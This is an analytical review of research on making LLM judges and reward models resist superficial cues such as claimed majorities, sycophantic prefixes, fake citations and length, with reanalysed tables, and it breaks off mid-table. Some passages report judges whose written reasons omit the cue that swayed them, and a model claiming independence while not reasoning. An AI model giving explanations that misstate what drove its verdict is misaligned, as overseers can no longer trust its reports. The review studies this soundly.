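In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang and colleagues set r to one half. Their method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), uses exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each reduced to one right and one wrong option. A claim about popular opinion follows the options, for example that 90% of people prefer option A. The claim backs the right option in half of the examples and the wrong option in the other half, so a model can't gain accuracy by following or opposing it.

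The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. The reward has a small format part, worth 0.1, and a larger part that depends on both the answer and the claim:

| | Model picks the right option | Model picks the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Claim backs the wrong option | 1 + g₁ | −g₁ |
| Claim backs the right option | 1 | −g₂ |

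The model receives a bonus of g₁ for resisting a misleading claim and a penalty of g₁ for following one. Wang and colleagues give no bonus for agreeing with a correct claim because they wanted to avoid teaching the model to follow every claim. They conclude that the best policy under this reward must ignore the claim.

That conclusion is wrong for a model that is unsure of the answer. Let p now be the model's probability, based on the question alone, that the option backed by the claim is right. The expected rewards are

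**following the claim: p − (1 − p)·g₁**

**opposing the claim: (1 − p)·(1 + g₁) − p·g₂**

The two are equal when

**p = (1 + 2g₁) / (2 + 2g₁ + g₂)**

The indifference point equals one half only if g₂ is twice g₁. The values in the paper's appendix, g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = 0.3, put it at 0.61. A model that assigns a 55% chance of being right to the option the claim supports therefore gets a higher reward, on average, by picking the other one. A model with no idea of the answer can expect 0.60 from opposing the claim, 0.25 from following it and 0.43 from tossing a coin. The best policy is the same as under a plain reward of 1 or 0 on data where the claim is wrong 61% of the time.

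Raising g₂ to 1 would remove this tilt. Dropping both extra terms would also remove it, because on balanced data a plain accuracy reward already puts the indifference point at one half. But the extra terms seemed to help. Without them, the robustness rate (the share of verdicts that stayed the same under a misleading claim) was 65.8%, compared with 80.0% for the full reward and 63.6% for the untrained model.

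The researchers' version of GRPO may explain why, because it subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2 points when the claim is misleading and by 1.3 points when it is correct, so questions with misleading claims have about one and a half times as much influence on training. The usual division would cancel most of that difference. Part of the gain in robustness may come from this bias against the claim rather than the balanced data.

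### How far the trained model ignored the claim

Wang and colleagues tested the model on 432 questions in four new subjects and 246 held-out questions in the subjects used for training. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

| Questions | Model | No claim (%) | Correct claim (%) | Misleading claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Untrained | 77.0 | 83.8 | 70.1 |
| | EIT | 84.4 | 91.9 | 83.3 |
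| Training subjects | Untrained | 66.2 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| | EIT | 80.8 | 78.3 | 68.7 |

On the new subjects, accuracy with a misleading claim rose by 13 points, to well above the 75.2% of the much larger, untrained Qwen3-14B. About half of that gain reflects better answers in general, since accuracy without a claim also rose by 7 points. The rest comes from resistance to the misleading claim, which lowered accuracy by 7 points before training and by 1 point after.

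A model that ignored the claim would have the same accuracy in all three columns. The trained model was still 8.6 points more accurate with a correct claim than with a misleading one, down from 13.7 before training. On the training subjects, that gap grew slightly, from 8.0 to 9.6 points, and a misleading claim now lowered accuracy by 12 points instead of 3. Qwen3-1.7B's gap roughly halved on both sets of questions. There is therefore strong evidence that EIT makes Qwen3-4B more accurate, but mixed evidence that it makes a model less dependent on the claim.

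Neither gap indicates overcorrection, because the trained models still leaned towards the claim on average. The balanced data seem to have mattered here. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-4B, which they call Wrong-Only, on misleading claims alone (r = 1).

| Training | Verdicts unchanged by a misleading claim (%) | Verdicts unchanged by a correct claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 90.4 |
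| Wrong-Only | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Balanced claims | 80.0 | 89.7 |

Wrong-Only did best on misleading claims, but a correct claim changed 29% of its verdicts. If it was at least as accurate without a claim as the untrained model, which was right 77% of the time, at most 23% of its verdicts could have changed from wrong to right. Correct claims must then have changed at least 6% from right to wrong. This is the most direct evidence that one-sided data teach a model to oppose a cue, since the two trained versions differ only in which option the claims backed.

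### Cues that were not in the training data

If the model had learned to ignore irrelevant remarks in general, it should also resist cues that were absent from its training. Wang and colleagues tested three such cues.

Training made false expert endorsements slightly less effective. On the new subjects, accuracy under a false endorsement rose from 73.1% to 75.6%, and the robustness rate rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy when experts supposedly backed the wrong option rose from 26.5% to 43%, still far below the trained model's 85% without a cue.

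The largest gain was for distraction, meaning an irrelevant remark such as that a person collects stamps. Accuracy in the misleading condition rose from 45.9% to 85.0%. However, the untrained model's distraction results differ by at most 0.1 point between the two sets of questions, even though its accuracy without cues differs by 11 points, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. On the medical test MedQA, the untrained model was right 81.5% of the time despite such remarks, so a gain of 39 points probably overstates the transfer.

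The trained model also did worse when the remark supposedly backed the right option (77.5%) than when it backed the wrong one (85.0%). Overcorrection would produce this pattern, but it is unclear how a remark about stamps could back either option.

Training on claims did not reduce the model's bias toward the first option. Before training, the model was right 93% of the time when the right option came first and 48% of the time when it came second. After training, the figures were 90% and 41%. This is consistent with the difference between the two cues, since a claim is a statement the model can weigh and the order of the options is not.

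A further experiment used only correct endorsements, to check that training hadn't made the model too quick to reject them. An endorsement raised accuracy from 77.3% to 84.7% before training, and from 76.7% to 89.3% after it. Wang and colleagues infer that the model verifies endorsements instead of rejecting them all. That may be right, and a model that checks what experts recommend is arguably more useful than one that ignores them. But the gain shows that the model isn't independent of the cue by the researchers' own definition, which requires each answer to have the same probability whatever the cue.

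All these tests use multiple-choice questions with a known answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown EIT works for open-ended judging, where quality is a matter of degree and the cue is often part of the answer.

### Judges that score higher with the cues present

Zhou and colleagues' judges grade open-ended answers, and their training data resemble the Wrong-Only data more than the balanced data. After bias-aware training, the judges chose the better answer more often in pairs with injected cues than in pairs without them. The generative judge chose correctly in 77.4% of pairs with cues and 72.1% of pairs without. The discriminative judge based on Llama-3.1-8B did so in 83.7% and 77.2%, respectively.

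A judge that merely ignored the cues would have about the same accuracy on both versions, unless the altered pairs were easier. The table shows the share of all pairs whose verdicts changed in each direction, calculated from the published accuracies and BSRs.

| Judge | Training | Right, then wrong (%) | Wrong, then right (%) | Unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary pairs | 15.1 | 6.9 | 78 |
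| | Bias-aware | 7.8 | 13.1 | 79 |
| Discriminative, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary pairs | 25.6 | 5.5 | 69 |
| | Bias-aware | 9.2 | 14.2 | 77 |
| Discriminative, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary pairs | 24.9 | 5.1 | 70 |
| | Bias-aware | 7.2 | 13.7 | 79 |

Adding cue-bearing data to the generative judge's training barely affected how many verdicts changed, but it did affect the direction of the changes. With ordinary training, about twice as many verdicts went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and bias-aware training nearly reversed that ratio. The discriminative judges became more consistent, by 8 or 9 points, and most of their remaining changes also went from wrong to right. Random inconsistency would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in both directions.

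The simplest explanation is that the judges learned to mark down the answer a cue favours, which helps on most test pairs because that answer is the worse one.

A serious rival explanation is that rewriting and filtering made the altered pairs easier to judge than the originals, so that even a judge that ignored every cue would do better on them. Results from judges trained on ordinary pairs can't rule this out, because a strong bias toward the cues could hide the benefit of easier pairs.

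Results for each cue would help to separate the two explanations. For example, nobody rewrote the answers in the pairs for position, a claimed majority and a pause for thought, so a rise in accuracy on those pairs couldn't come from a wider gap in quality. But neither version of the paper gives results for each cue after training.

Separate results for the statements of gender and race would be even more informative. A judge that learned in training to reject these statements should lose accuracy on the 624 test pairs where they accompany the better answer, while a judge that ignored them should not. The overall figures combine these pairs with 2,380 others on which rejecting the cue helps. If the Llama-based judge's accuracy on the 624 pairs stayed at 77.2%, its accuracy on the others must have reached about 85% to produce the overall 83.7%. If its accuracy on the 624 pairs fell, its accuracy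 on the others must have risen even more. Zhou and colleagues must already have the results that would settle this part of the question.

Varying the amount of cue-bearing data does not clearly show whether training taught the judges to reject cues. If it did, more of this data might be expected to widen the gap between injected and clean accuracy, but the gap did not grow steadily for either judge. For the generative judge, it was 5.3 points with one cue-bearing pair for every four ordinary ones, then 0.2, 8.9 and 6.9 points with two, three and four. For the discriminative judge based on Qwen, it was 5.0 points with one cue-bearing answer and 5.2 with four.

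Training can remove much of a judge's preference for a cue without making the judge penalise it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports on reward models fine-tuned with counterfactual examples of length, jargon and vagueness. The models favoured longer answers in 60.1% of comparisons before this training and 45.2% afterwards, while people did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figure fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human 20.9%. On average, the models moved towards human preferences without passing them, though they may still have overcorrected on particular pairs, and human preferences are not a perfect standard.

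### A four-word prefix

Li and colleagues, who developed the DIR penalty, ran an experiment on sycophancy that avoids the problem of rewriting. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers in a preference dataset and varied how often it appeared on the chosen answer. They then tested reward models on unaltered pairs and on the same pairs with the prefix added to the worse answer. The table shows accuracy when 80% of the training data contained the prefix.

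| Prefix on the chosen answer in training | Standard model, unaltered pairs (%) | Standard model, prefix on worse answer (%) | DIR, unaltered pairs (%) | DIR, prefix on worse answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 82.3 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 92.2 |
| 50% of the time | 86.3 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| 70% of the time | 86.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

When the prefix appeared mostly on rejected answers, the standard model was 8.4 points more accurate with it than without it. The content of the answers was otherwise identical, so the model must have used the prefix as evidence against an answer. When the prefix was split evenly between chosen and rejected answers, the two accuracies were almost equal, as the formula predicts for r = 0.5. When it appeared mostly on chosen answers, the model favored answers with the prefix and was less accurate.

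So a judge can produce the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' results by learning to reject the cue, even though the prefix here was on the worse answer only 70% of the time. The cue doesn't have to be common either. When only 20% of the training data contained the prefix, in the same proportions, the standard model's accuracy still rose from 85.5% to 91.0%. This doesn't prove that Zhou and colleagues' judges do the same, since a fixed sentence is much easier to recognise than a confident tone.

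DIR is supposed to remove information about the prefix, yet the DIR model also did better when the worse answer carried it. The difference was 4 points even when the training split was equal. Some of this may be chance, because the difference disappeared when 40% of the data contained the prefix. It may also be partly reasonable, since "Yes, you are right" is a flaw in a reply to someone who has made no claim, and a good judge might deduct something for it. Li and colleagues didn't put the prefix on the better answer, so we can't tell from their test how many good answers either model would reject.

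### What the written reasons show

A generative judge explains its verdicts, so its text might show whether it ignores a cue. Wang and colleagues examined 50 reasoning samples from each of three versions of their model: one untrained, one trained with EIT, and one given supervised fine-tuning on examples of correct reasoning about the same questions. The table shows how often each feature appeared.

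| Model | Uses knowledge of the subject (%) | Works through the problem (%) | Gives reasons for rejecting the claim (%) | Talks about thinking independently (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 45 | 8 | 15 |
| Supervised | 12 | 12 | 5 | 89 |
| EIT | 87 | 91 | 78 | 72 |

The supervised model usually wrote that it would reason independently, then showed little reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this performative independence. In one example, the prompt contains a question about the concentration of acetic acid in a wine and a note that 62 people believe the answer is B. B is correct, but the supervised model writes that popular opinion should not influence its judgment, calculates nothing and picks A. The EIT model does the calculation and picks B.

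In this example, talk of independence amounts to opposing a true claim. The same happens in two other published examples, about number theory and perfect squares. In four others, the cue is a false appeal to experts or research, and the supervised model picks the endorsed option every time. In three, it writes that the endorsement matches its own analysis. In the fourth, it writes that authority should not influence its judgment, but follows the authority anyway. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

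The accuracy figures give a different picture from the text. On the new subjects, the supervised Qwen3-4B was right 85.2% of the time with a correct claim and 80.5% with a misleading one, a gap of 4.7 points compared with 8.6 for the EIT model. It also answered 82% of the questions correctly without a claim, which would be hard to achieve by guessing. A model can therefore answer correctly without writing out the work, and can still be influenced by the claim when it does write it out. The smaller supervised model fits the researchers' account better, since its accuracy without a claim fell from 84% to 52%.

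Judges can also omit the cue from the reasons they give. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, labelling each text with a source or a date. GPT-4o picked the first answer to an everyday question 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but only 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. Attributing the first answer to an expert and the second to an unknown source had a similar but smaller effect, with GPT-4o picking the first answer 62% of the time, against 44% when the sources were reversed.

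None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities of the winning text, such as clarity or completeness. But the instructions asked for the verdict first and a brief reason afterwards, so the reason could not have shaped the verdict. A judge that reasons before choosing may be more likely to mention what influenced its verdict. In the published examples from Wang and colleagues' untrained model, the model often mentions the claim in its reasoning and then follows it.

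Neither experiment tested a judge trained on preference pairs that contain cues. Such a judge's reward depends only on its final choice, so it gets the same reward for inventing a fault in a confident answer as for finding a real error. If it rejects answers for their tone, its explanations may never mention tone.

### Putting the cue on the better answer

The verdicts themselves can settle the question if the test places the cue on each side in turn. The explanations that fit Zhou and colleagues' results make different predictions:

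| What the judge has learned | Accuracy with the cue on the worse answer | Accuracy with the cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| To follow the cue | Falls | Rises |
| To ignore the cue | Same | Same |
| To ignore the cue, but the altered pairs are easier | Rises | Rises |
| To hold the cue against an answer | Rises | Falls |

Lukassen and colleagues ran this kind of test on judges without bias-aware training, and fake citations produced the pattern in the last row. Nobody appears to have run it on judges trained with rejected answers that contain superficial cues.

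Some existing benchmarks come close to distinguishing ignoring a cue from penalizing it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) splits RewardBench by whether the preferred answer has more or less of a feature than the other answer. Two older corrections for length often raised accuracy where the preferred answer was shorter and lowered it where the preferred answer was longer. An overall score would hide this tradeoff. But these are natural pairs, so the losses might reflect either a penalty on length or a failure to credit the extra information in longer answers.

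RM-Bench controls style more carefully, since the wrong answer is the more elaborately styled one in its hard pairs and the right answer is in its easy pairs. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, penalising both length and the sycophantic prefix raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 39.9% to 46.9% and lowered it on the easy pairs only from 89.0% to 88.0%, which is good evidence that the penalties did not overcorrect for style. The reweighting that Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried lowered accuracy on the easy pairs by as much as it raised accuracy on the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues tested their judges on RM-Bench but published only the overall score, so their judges could fit either pattern.

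The easiest cue to test directly would be the claim that most people prefer one answer. JudgeBiasBench has 500 pairs in which the prompt makes this claim about the worse answer. Switching it to the better answer would take one edit per prompt, with no rewriting or filtering. For tone, length and formatting, the developer would have a model add the cue to the better answer and remove it from the worse one, then apply the same quality check as before. If the trained judges' accuracy then fell below its clean level, they would be holding the cue against good answers.

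## What the training costs, and when prompting does as well

Training a judge against superficial cues can make it worse at ordinary grading, for example if it learns to mark down detailed answers that deserve credit. Zhou and colleagues say their judges largely keep their general ability. That is fair for their discriminative judges, but the generative one probably lost some of its ability.

### Scores on the general benchmarks

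The table compares each bias-aware judge with a counterpart trained without cue-bearing data. Each cell gives the counterpart's score first. The generative counterpart was trained in the same two stages, while the discriminative ones used the hinge loss instead of InfoNCE.

| Judge | Clean accuracy (%) | RewardBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | RMB (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1 → 72.1 | 80.4 → 79.7 | 53.4 → 49.7 | 61.6 → 60.7 | 61.8 → 59.3 |
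| Discriminative, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0 → 75.5 | 89.9 → 90.6 | 60.9 → 58.3 | 71.0 → 71.6 | 69.8 → 71.3 |
| Discriminative, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 → 77.2 | 89.4 → 89.9 | 60.6 → 56.6 | 72.1 → 73.0 | 67.3 → 70.1 |

The generative judge did worse on all four benchmarks. The discriminative judges improved on three but did worse on JudgeBench, where the wrong answers contain subtle errors.

The drops on JudgeBench amount to only 13, 9 and 14 of its 350 pairs. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many pairs only one of the two judges gets right, which determines whether gaps of this size exceed chance. If that number is a quarter of the pairs, the gap would have to reach about 18 pairs to fall outside the 95% margin of error. The differences of less than a point on RewardBench are also well within chance. RMB has over 18,000 pairs, so a difference of almost a point there may exceed sampling error, but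 repeating the training could easily shift the score as much. The Llama-based judge's loss of 2.6 points in clean accuracy is harder to explain by sampling error.

Other training runs strengthen the evidence for the generative judge's losses. All nine versions that Zhou and colleagues trained with GRPO on cue-bearing data scored below the counterpart on both JudgeBench (40.6% to 51.7%) and RM-Bench (51.0% to 60.9%). Some of the training variations may have lowered scores themselves, and the single counterpart may have had a lucky run. Still, the consistently lower scores suggest a real loss of a few points.

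Bias-aware training lowers the score less than some other choices do. The JudgeBench score was 49.7% with GPT-4o as the teacher, 42.3% with DeepSeek-R1, and 40.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Removing the format penalty lowered it from 49.7% to 42.9%.

The cue-bearing data don't seem to have caused the discriminative judges' drop on JudgeBench. The next table shows how adding these data affected the Qwen-based judge under each loss.

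| Loss | RewardBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | RMB (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 89.9 → 88.9 | 60.9 → 63.1 | 71.0 → 71.6 | 69.8 → 71.2 |
| InfoNCE | 87.4 → 90.6 | 62.3 → 58.3 | 72.6 → 71.6 | 67.5 → 71.3 |

After the data were added, the judge got eight more JudgeBench pairs right with the hinge loss but 14 fewer with InfoNCE. Only the RM-Bench gain appears with both losses, and RM-Bench partly measures resistance to style. A developer who worries about subtle errors could keep the hinge loss, since InfoNCE lowered the BSR by only another two points.

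Whether ability is "preserved" also depends on the starting point. Before any judge training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.3% on RewardBench, 37.1% on JudgeBench and 45.8% on RM-Bench as a generative judge. The bias-aware version scores at least 11 points higher on each. Reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs would have raised the scores slightly more, but the accuracy lost by training against superficial cues is small compared with the overall gain.

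### More cue-bearing data

The cost grows if a developer uses more cue-bearing pairs. Zhou and colleagues varied their number for every four ordinary pairs in the generative judge's training:

| Cue-bearing : ordinary | BSR (%) | RewardBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | RMB (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 4 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| 1 : 4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
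| 2 : 4 | 15.1 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| 3 : 4 | 11.1 | 72.3 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| 4 : 4 | 11.9 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 53.2 | 56.5 |

The first step brought all of the benefit. After that, the BSR fluctuated without improving, while the general scores mostly fell. RMB fell at every step, by 8.4 points in total, far more than sampling error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the share of cue-bearing data, and the table supports this.

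The discriminative judge was less sensitive. Raising the number of cue-bearing answers per ordinary rejected answer from one to four lowered its scores by 1.5 points on RewardBench, 1.3 on RM-Bench, 1.2 on JudgeBench and 0.3 on RMB.

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for these losses. The first is that cue-bearing examples dilute what the judge learns about quality. If the total amount of training stayed the same, the share of ordinary pairs fell from 80% at the lowest ratio to 50% at the highest. GRPO makes the dilution worse, because the judge learns nothing more from pairs it always gets right, yet they still use up training time.

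The second explanation is that the judge overfits to the cues. GPT-4o wrote most of the cue-bearing answers, and a judge can learn to recognise their exaggerated tone or formatting instead of looking for errors. That skill doesn't help on JudgeBench, where both answers in a pair come from the same model and are written in much the same style.

A third possibility is that the judge ignores real quality. If it has learned to discount length and specific detail, it will undervalue thorough answers. This matters most on a test like RMB, which measures helpfulness in realistic situations and shows the steadiest decline.

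The sweep can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three predict lower scores as the share of cue-bearing data rises. Training a judge on half as many ordinary pairs and no cue-bearing ones would show how much of the loss comes from dilution. If that judge's scores stayed high, the loss would have to come from something judges learn from the cue-bearing answers.

Zhou and colleagues gave bias-aware training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For both kinds of judge, scores on all four general benchmarks rose steadily with model size, as did accuracy with and without injected cues. But the comparison doesn't include models trained without the cues, so it doesn't show whether larger judges lose less from the training.

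### Stronger penalties

A penalty inside the reward model has a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues tried seven strengths of the DIR penalty, from λ = 0.1 to λ = 10. At 0.1, the reward model behaved much like one with ordinary training. Accuracy on RewardBench was highest at λ = 1 and considerably lower at 10, where the link between length and score was weakest.

The effect of a strong penalty is clearer on RM-Bench. Style favours the right answer in its easy pairs and the wrong answer in its hard pairs, while both answers in its normal pairs have the same style.

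| Penalty | Hard (%) | Normal (%) | Easy (%) | Average of the three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 70.1 |
| λ = 10 | 64.4 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 70.2 |

The stronger penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.5 points, but lowered it by 14 points on easy pairs and by only 2.3 on normal pairs. The normal pairs are a better guide to the judge's ability than the easy ones, since style can't help or hurt there. A judge that favours elaborate answers gets many easy pairs right for the wrong reason, so losing those points doesn't mean it has become worse at judging quality. Li and colleagues do consider the loss on easy pairs a drawback, because simple cues often lead to the right answer there.

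The same caution applies to the other benchmarks. If longer answers are usually better in a test set, a judge's score will fall when it stops rewarding length, even if it assesses quality as well as before. The drop on RewardBench at λ = 10 could therefore mean that the judge became less able to assess quality, that it stopped using a shortcut, or both. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs of answers with the same style would help distinguish these explanations.

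### Warning the judge, or asking it to check itself

If training has a cost, it is worth asking whether a judge needs it at all. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two alternatives that leave the judge's parameters unchanged:

- **Bias-aware prompting:** the prompt names a bias and warns the judge about it before it compares the answers.
- **Self-debiasing:** the judge gives a verdict as usual. It then examines that verdict for signs of a named bias and decides again.

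They compared these with a detector from Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. The detector is a separate model, fine-tuned to spot biased verdicts and explain what went wrong so that the judge can revise its choice. Yang and colleagues built it because they believe judges are too poor at self-reflection for prompting to remove deep-rooted biases, and because developers can't fine-tune closed models. In their tests with eight judges and four biases, the 8-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by an average of 18.5% and beat prompting methods by 12.8%.

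Yin and colleagues tried all three methods on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, with 500 examples for each of seven biases. The table shows the results for Gemma, the weakest of the three judges. The figures measure accuracy with the cue present, except for position bias, where they measure how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Cue | Ordinary prompt (%) | Warning (%) | Self-debiasing (%) | External detector (%) |
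|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Emotional tone | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Position | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 60.4 |
| Claimed majority | 90.2 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 92.6 |
| Formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 88.6 |
| Confident wording | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 91.6 |

Self-debiasing helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Warnings helped in 13 combinations, made no difference in one and slightly hurt in seven. A warning about formatting lowered accuracy for all three judges, by less than a percentage point each.

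Warnings worked best against fake citations. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong. A warning corrected 62 of these errors, while self-debiasing corrected only 28. In its self-critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still described its verdict as unbiased. Judges seem better at disregarding a cue from the start than at acknowledging its influence afterwards.

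The detector did much worse than in the original tests. It was trained on biases toward length, position, a claimed majority and emotional tone. On the three biases it hadn't seen, it made the judge less accurate in five of nine cases. It also made all three judges less consistent between the two answer orders, even though it was trained on position bias. Gemma's consistency fell by 23 points. One likely reason is that the judges are now more capable than the detector, so they more often change a sound verdict to a worse one when they follow its advice.

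There are two reasons to be careful with the good results. First, in the three tests that Yin and colleagues built, for citations, confidence and formatting, the cue is always on the wrong answer, so these tests can't reveal overcorrection. Yin and colleagues report that self-debiasing didn't turn correct verdicts on fake citations into wrong ones, but that doesn't rule it out. Second, they don't report accuracy on the same pairs without the cues, so some of the 21% that Claude got wrong may be ordinary mistakes.

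The second is that both methods name the bias being tested, while in practice nobody may know which cue is misleading the judge. Yin and colleagues also asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one. Averaged over the seven tests, accuracy was 91.2% with the ordinary prompt, 94.4% with self-debiasing that named the bias, and 93.0% with the general prompt. The general prompt therefore kept a little over half of the improvement. It kept much less for length, where accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named the bias.

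### When a warning turns real differences into ties

Many judges can declare a tie instead of choosing an answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that strict warnings can make a judge declare a tie even when one answer is clearly better.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of answers in which both answers reach the same correct conclusion. One question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, and both answers say Coahuila in Mexico. The plain answer gives every step of the evidence, while the other displays citations but leaves out a step. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. The researchers then gave five judges increasingly strict instructions. The table shows how often each judge chose the better, plain answer. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

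| Judge | No warning (%) | Don't prefer an answer merely for looking cited (%) | Ignore citation style, length and polish (%) | Correctness first, then completeness (%) | Tie if both are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97.5 | 91 | 71.5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90 | 25.5 |
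| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 99.5 | 97 | 43 | 52 |

The last column mostly shows that the judges followed instructions, because the prompt required a tie whenever both final answers were correct. The column before it is more worrying, because Gemma still declared a tie in 57% of its verdicts and Claude in 28.5%, even though that prompt explicitly allowed the judge to break a tie using the completeness of the evidence. Checks with obviously wrong answers would not have revealed the problem, since the three commercial judges still got at least 93% of those right.

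These results count against strict warnings but not mild ones. In another set of 100 pairs, the answer with citations was very slightly worse, and people mostly called the pair a tie. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of its verdicts, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10%. The mildest warning reduced all three figures to zero, and the judges did at most three points worse on the pairs with a real difference. Stricter warnings had no further benefit on the near-ties and made the judges do even worse on the pairs with a real difference.

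Zhao and colleagues also tested a fix that calls the judge twice. In the first call, the judge turns each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, evidence and missing steps, without citations or formatting. In the second, it compares the records. This raised the share of correct choices to between 96.5% and 100% for all five judges. Part of the judging probably happens in the first call, because the judge has to identify missing steps to write the record.

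The repair costs five to six times as much as a single call, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. A training run that needed 100,000 comparisons would cost about $2,000 instead of roughly $360. Self-debiasing also needs extra calls for every verdict, while a warning adds only a few words to the prompt. Training costs more at the start but adds nothing to the price of each verdict, so it suits developers who need many verdicts.

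Judges that must name a winner can't miss a difference between two answers by calling a tie, and discriminative judges rarely give two answers the same score. Both kinds can still choose the wrong answer.

### Editing a reward model instead of retraining it

A discriminative judge returns a number, so it can't follow a warning or write a critique of its own verdict. The closest equivalent is to change its internal activity while it runs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a method called CIRM, which works in three steps:

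1. Run the reward model on 500 examples and record how active each neuron is.
2. For each of five features (length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question), find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with it.
3. When scoring new answers, hold these neurons at their median activity, so that they no longer respond to the feature.

The researchers edited about 21,000 neurons in a reward model with 2 billion parameters, less than 2% of its neurons, and about 1,900 in one with 7 billion parameters. The next table compares CIRM with two older length corrections on RM-Bench.

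| Reward model | Correction | Hard (%) | Normal (%) | Easy (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 45.7 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 68.0 |
| | Length penalty | 51.3 | 71.6 | 84.0 | 68.9 |
| | Fitted length curve | 67.0 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| | CIRM | 47.6 | 71.9 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX (7B) | None | 49.8 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 71.3 |
| | Length penalty | 59.6 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 73.0 |
| | Fitted length curve | 80.1 | 74.1 | 59.6 | 71.3 |
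| | CIRM | 49.0 | 75.7 | 89.0 | 71.2 |

As the researchers emphasise, CIRM avoids the trade-off between hard and easy pairs, but mainly because it changes so little. It raised GRM's accuracy on hard pairs by about two points and slightly lowered FsfairX's. Both models were still almost 40 points more accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones. The fitted curve overcorrected FsfairX, which became 20 points more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones.

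CIRM looked more useful when the researchers used the reward models to choose training data for Llama-3-8B. The trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 37.5% with the original GRM, 41.9% with the edited GRM, and 40.6% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A simple length penalty on GRM gave a higher length-corrected rate, 44.5%, but lowered the uncorrected rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. CIRM raised both rates without making the trained model's answers shorter.

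Better ordinary preference data may be a stronger alternative for reward models. Zhou and colleagues tested two generations of Skywork reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which had bias-aware training. The newer one, trained on a larger and more carefully selected set of preferences, had a BSR of 11.4% and clean accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 20.6% and 79.8% for the older one. Bias-aware training of the same base model gave a slightly lower BSR of 9.3%, but it also gave lower clean accuracy, at 77.2%. Good data on that scale are expensive to collect, while a developer can generate cue-bearing answers automatically. Nobody seems to have added such answers to the larger dataset to see whether the benefits combine.

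### Cheap judges and strong judges

The need for training also depends on how biased the judge already is. Xu and colleagues compared fifteen judges on their overviews of the Moon, and the table shows ten of those judges. The second column gives the estimated number of points each judge awarded for the added empty clauses. The third shows how many of the five best overviews the judge's uncorrected ranking found.

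| Judge | Value of the empty clauses | Best overviews found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 50 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.45 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 60 |
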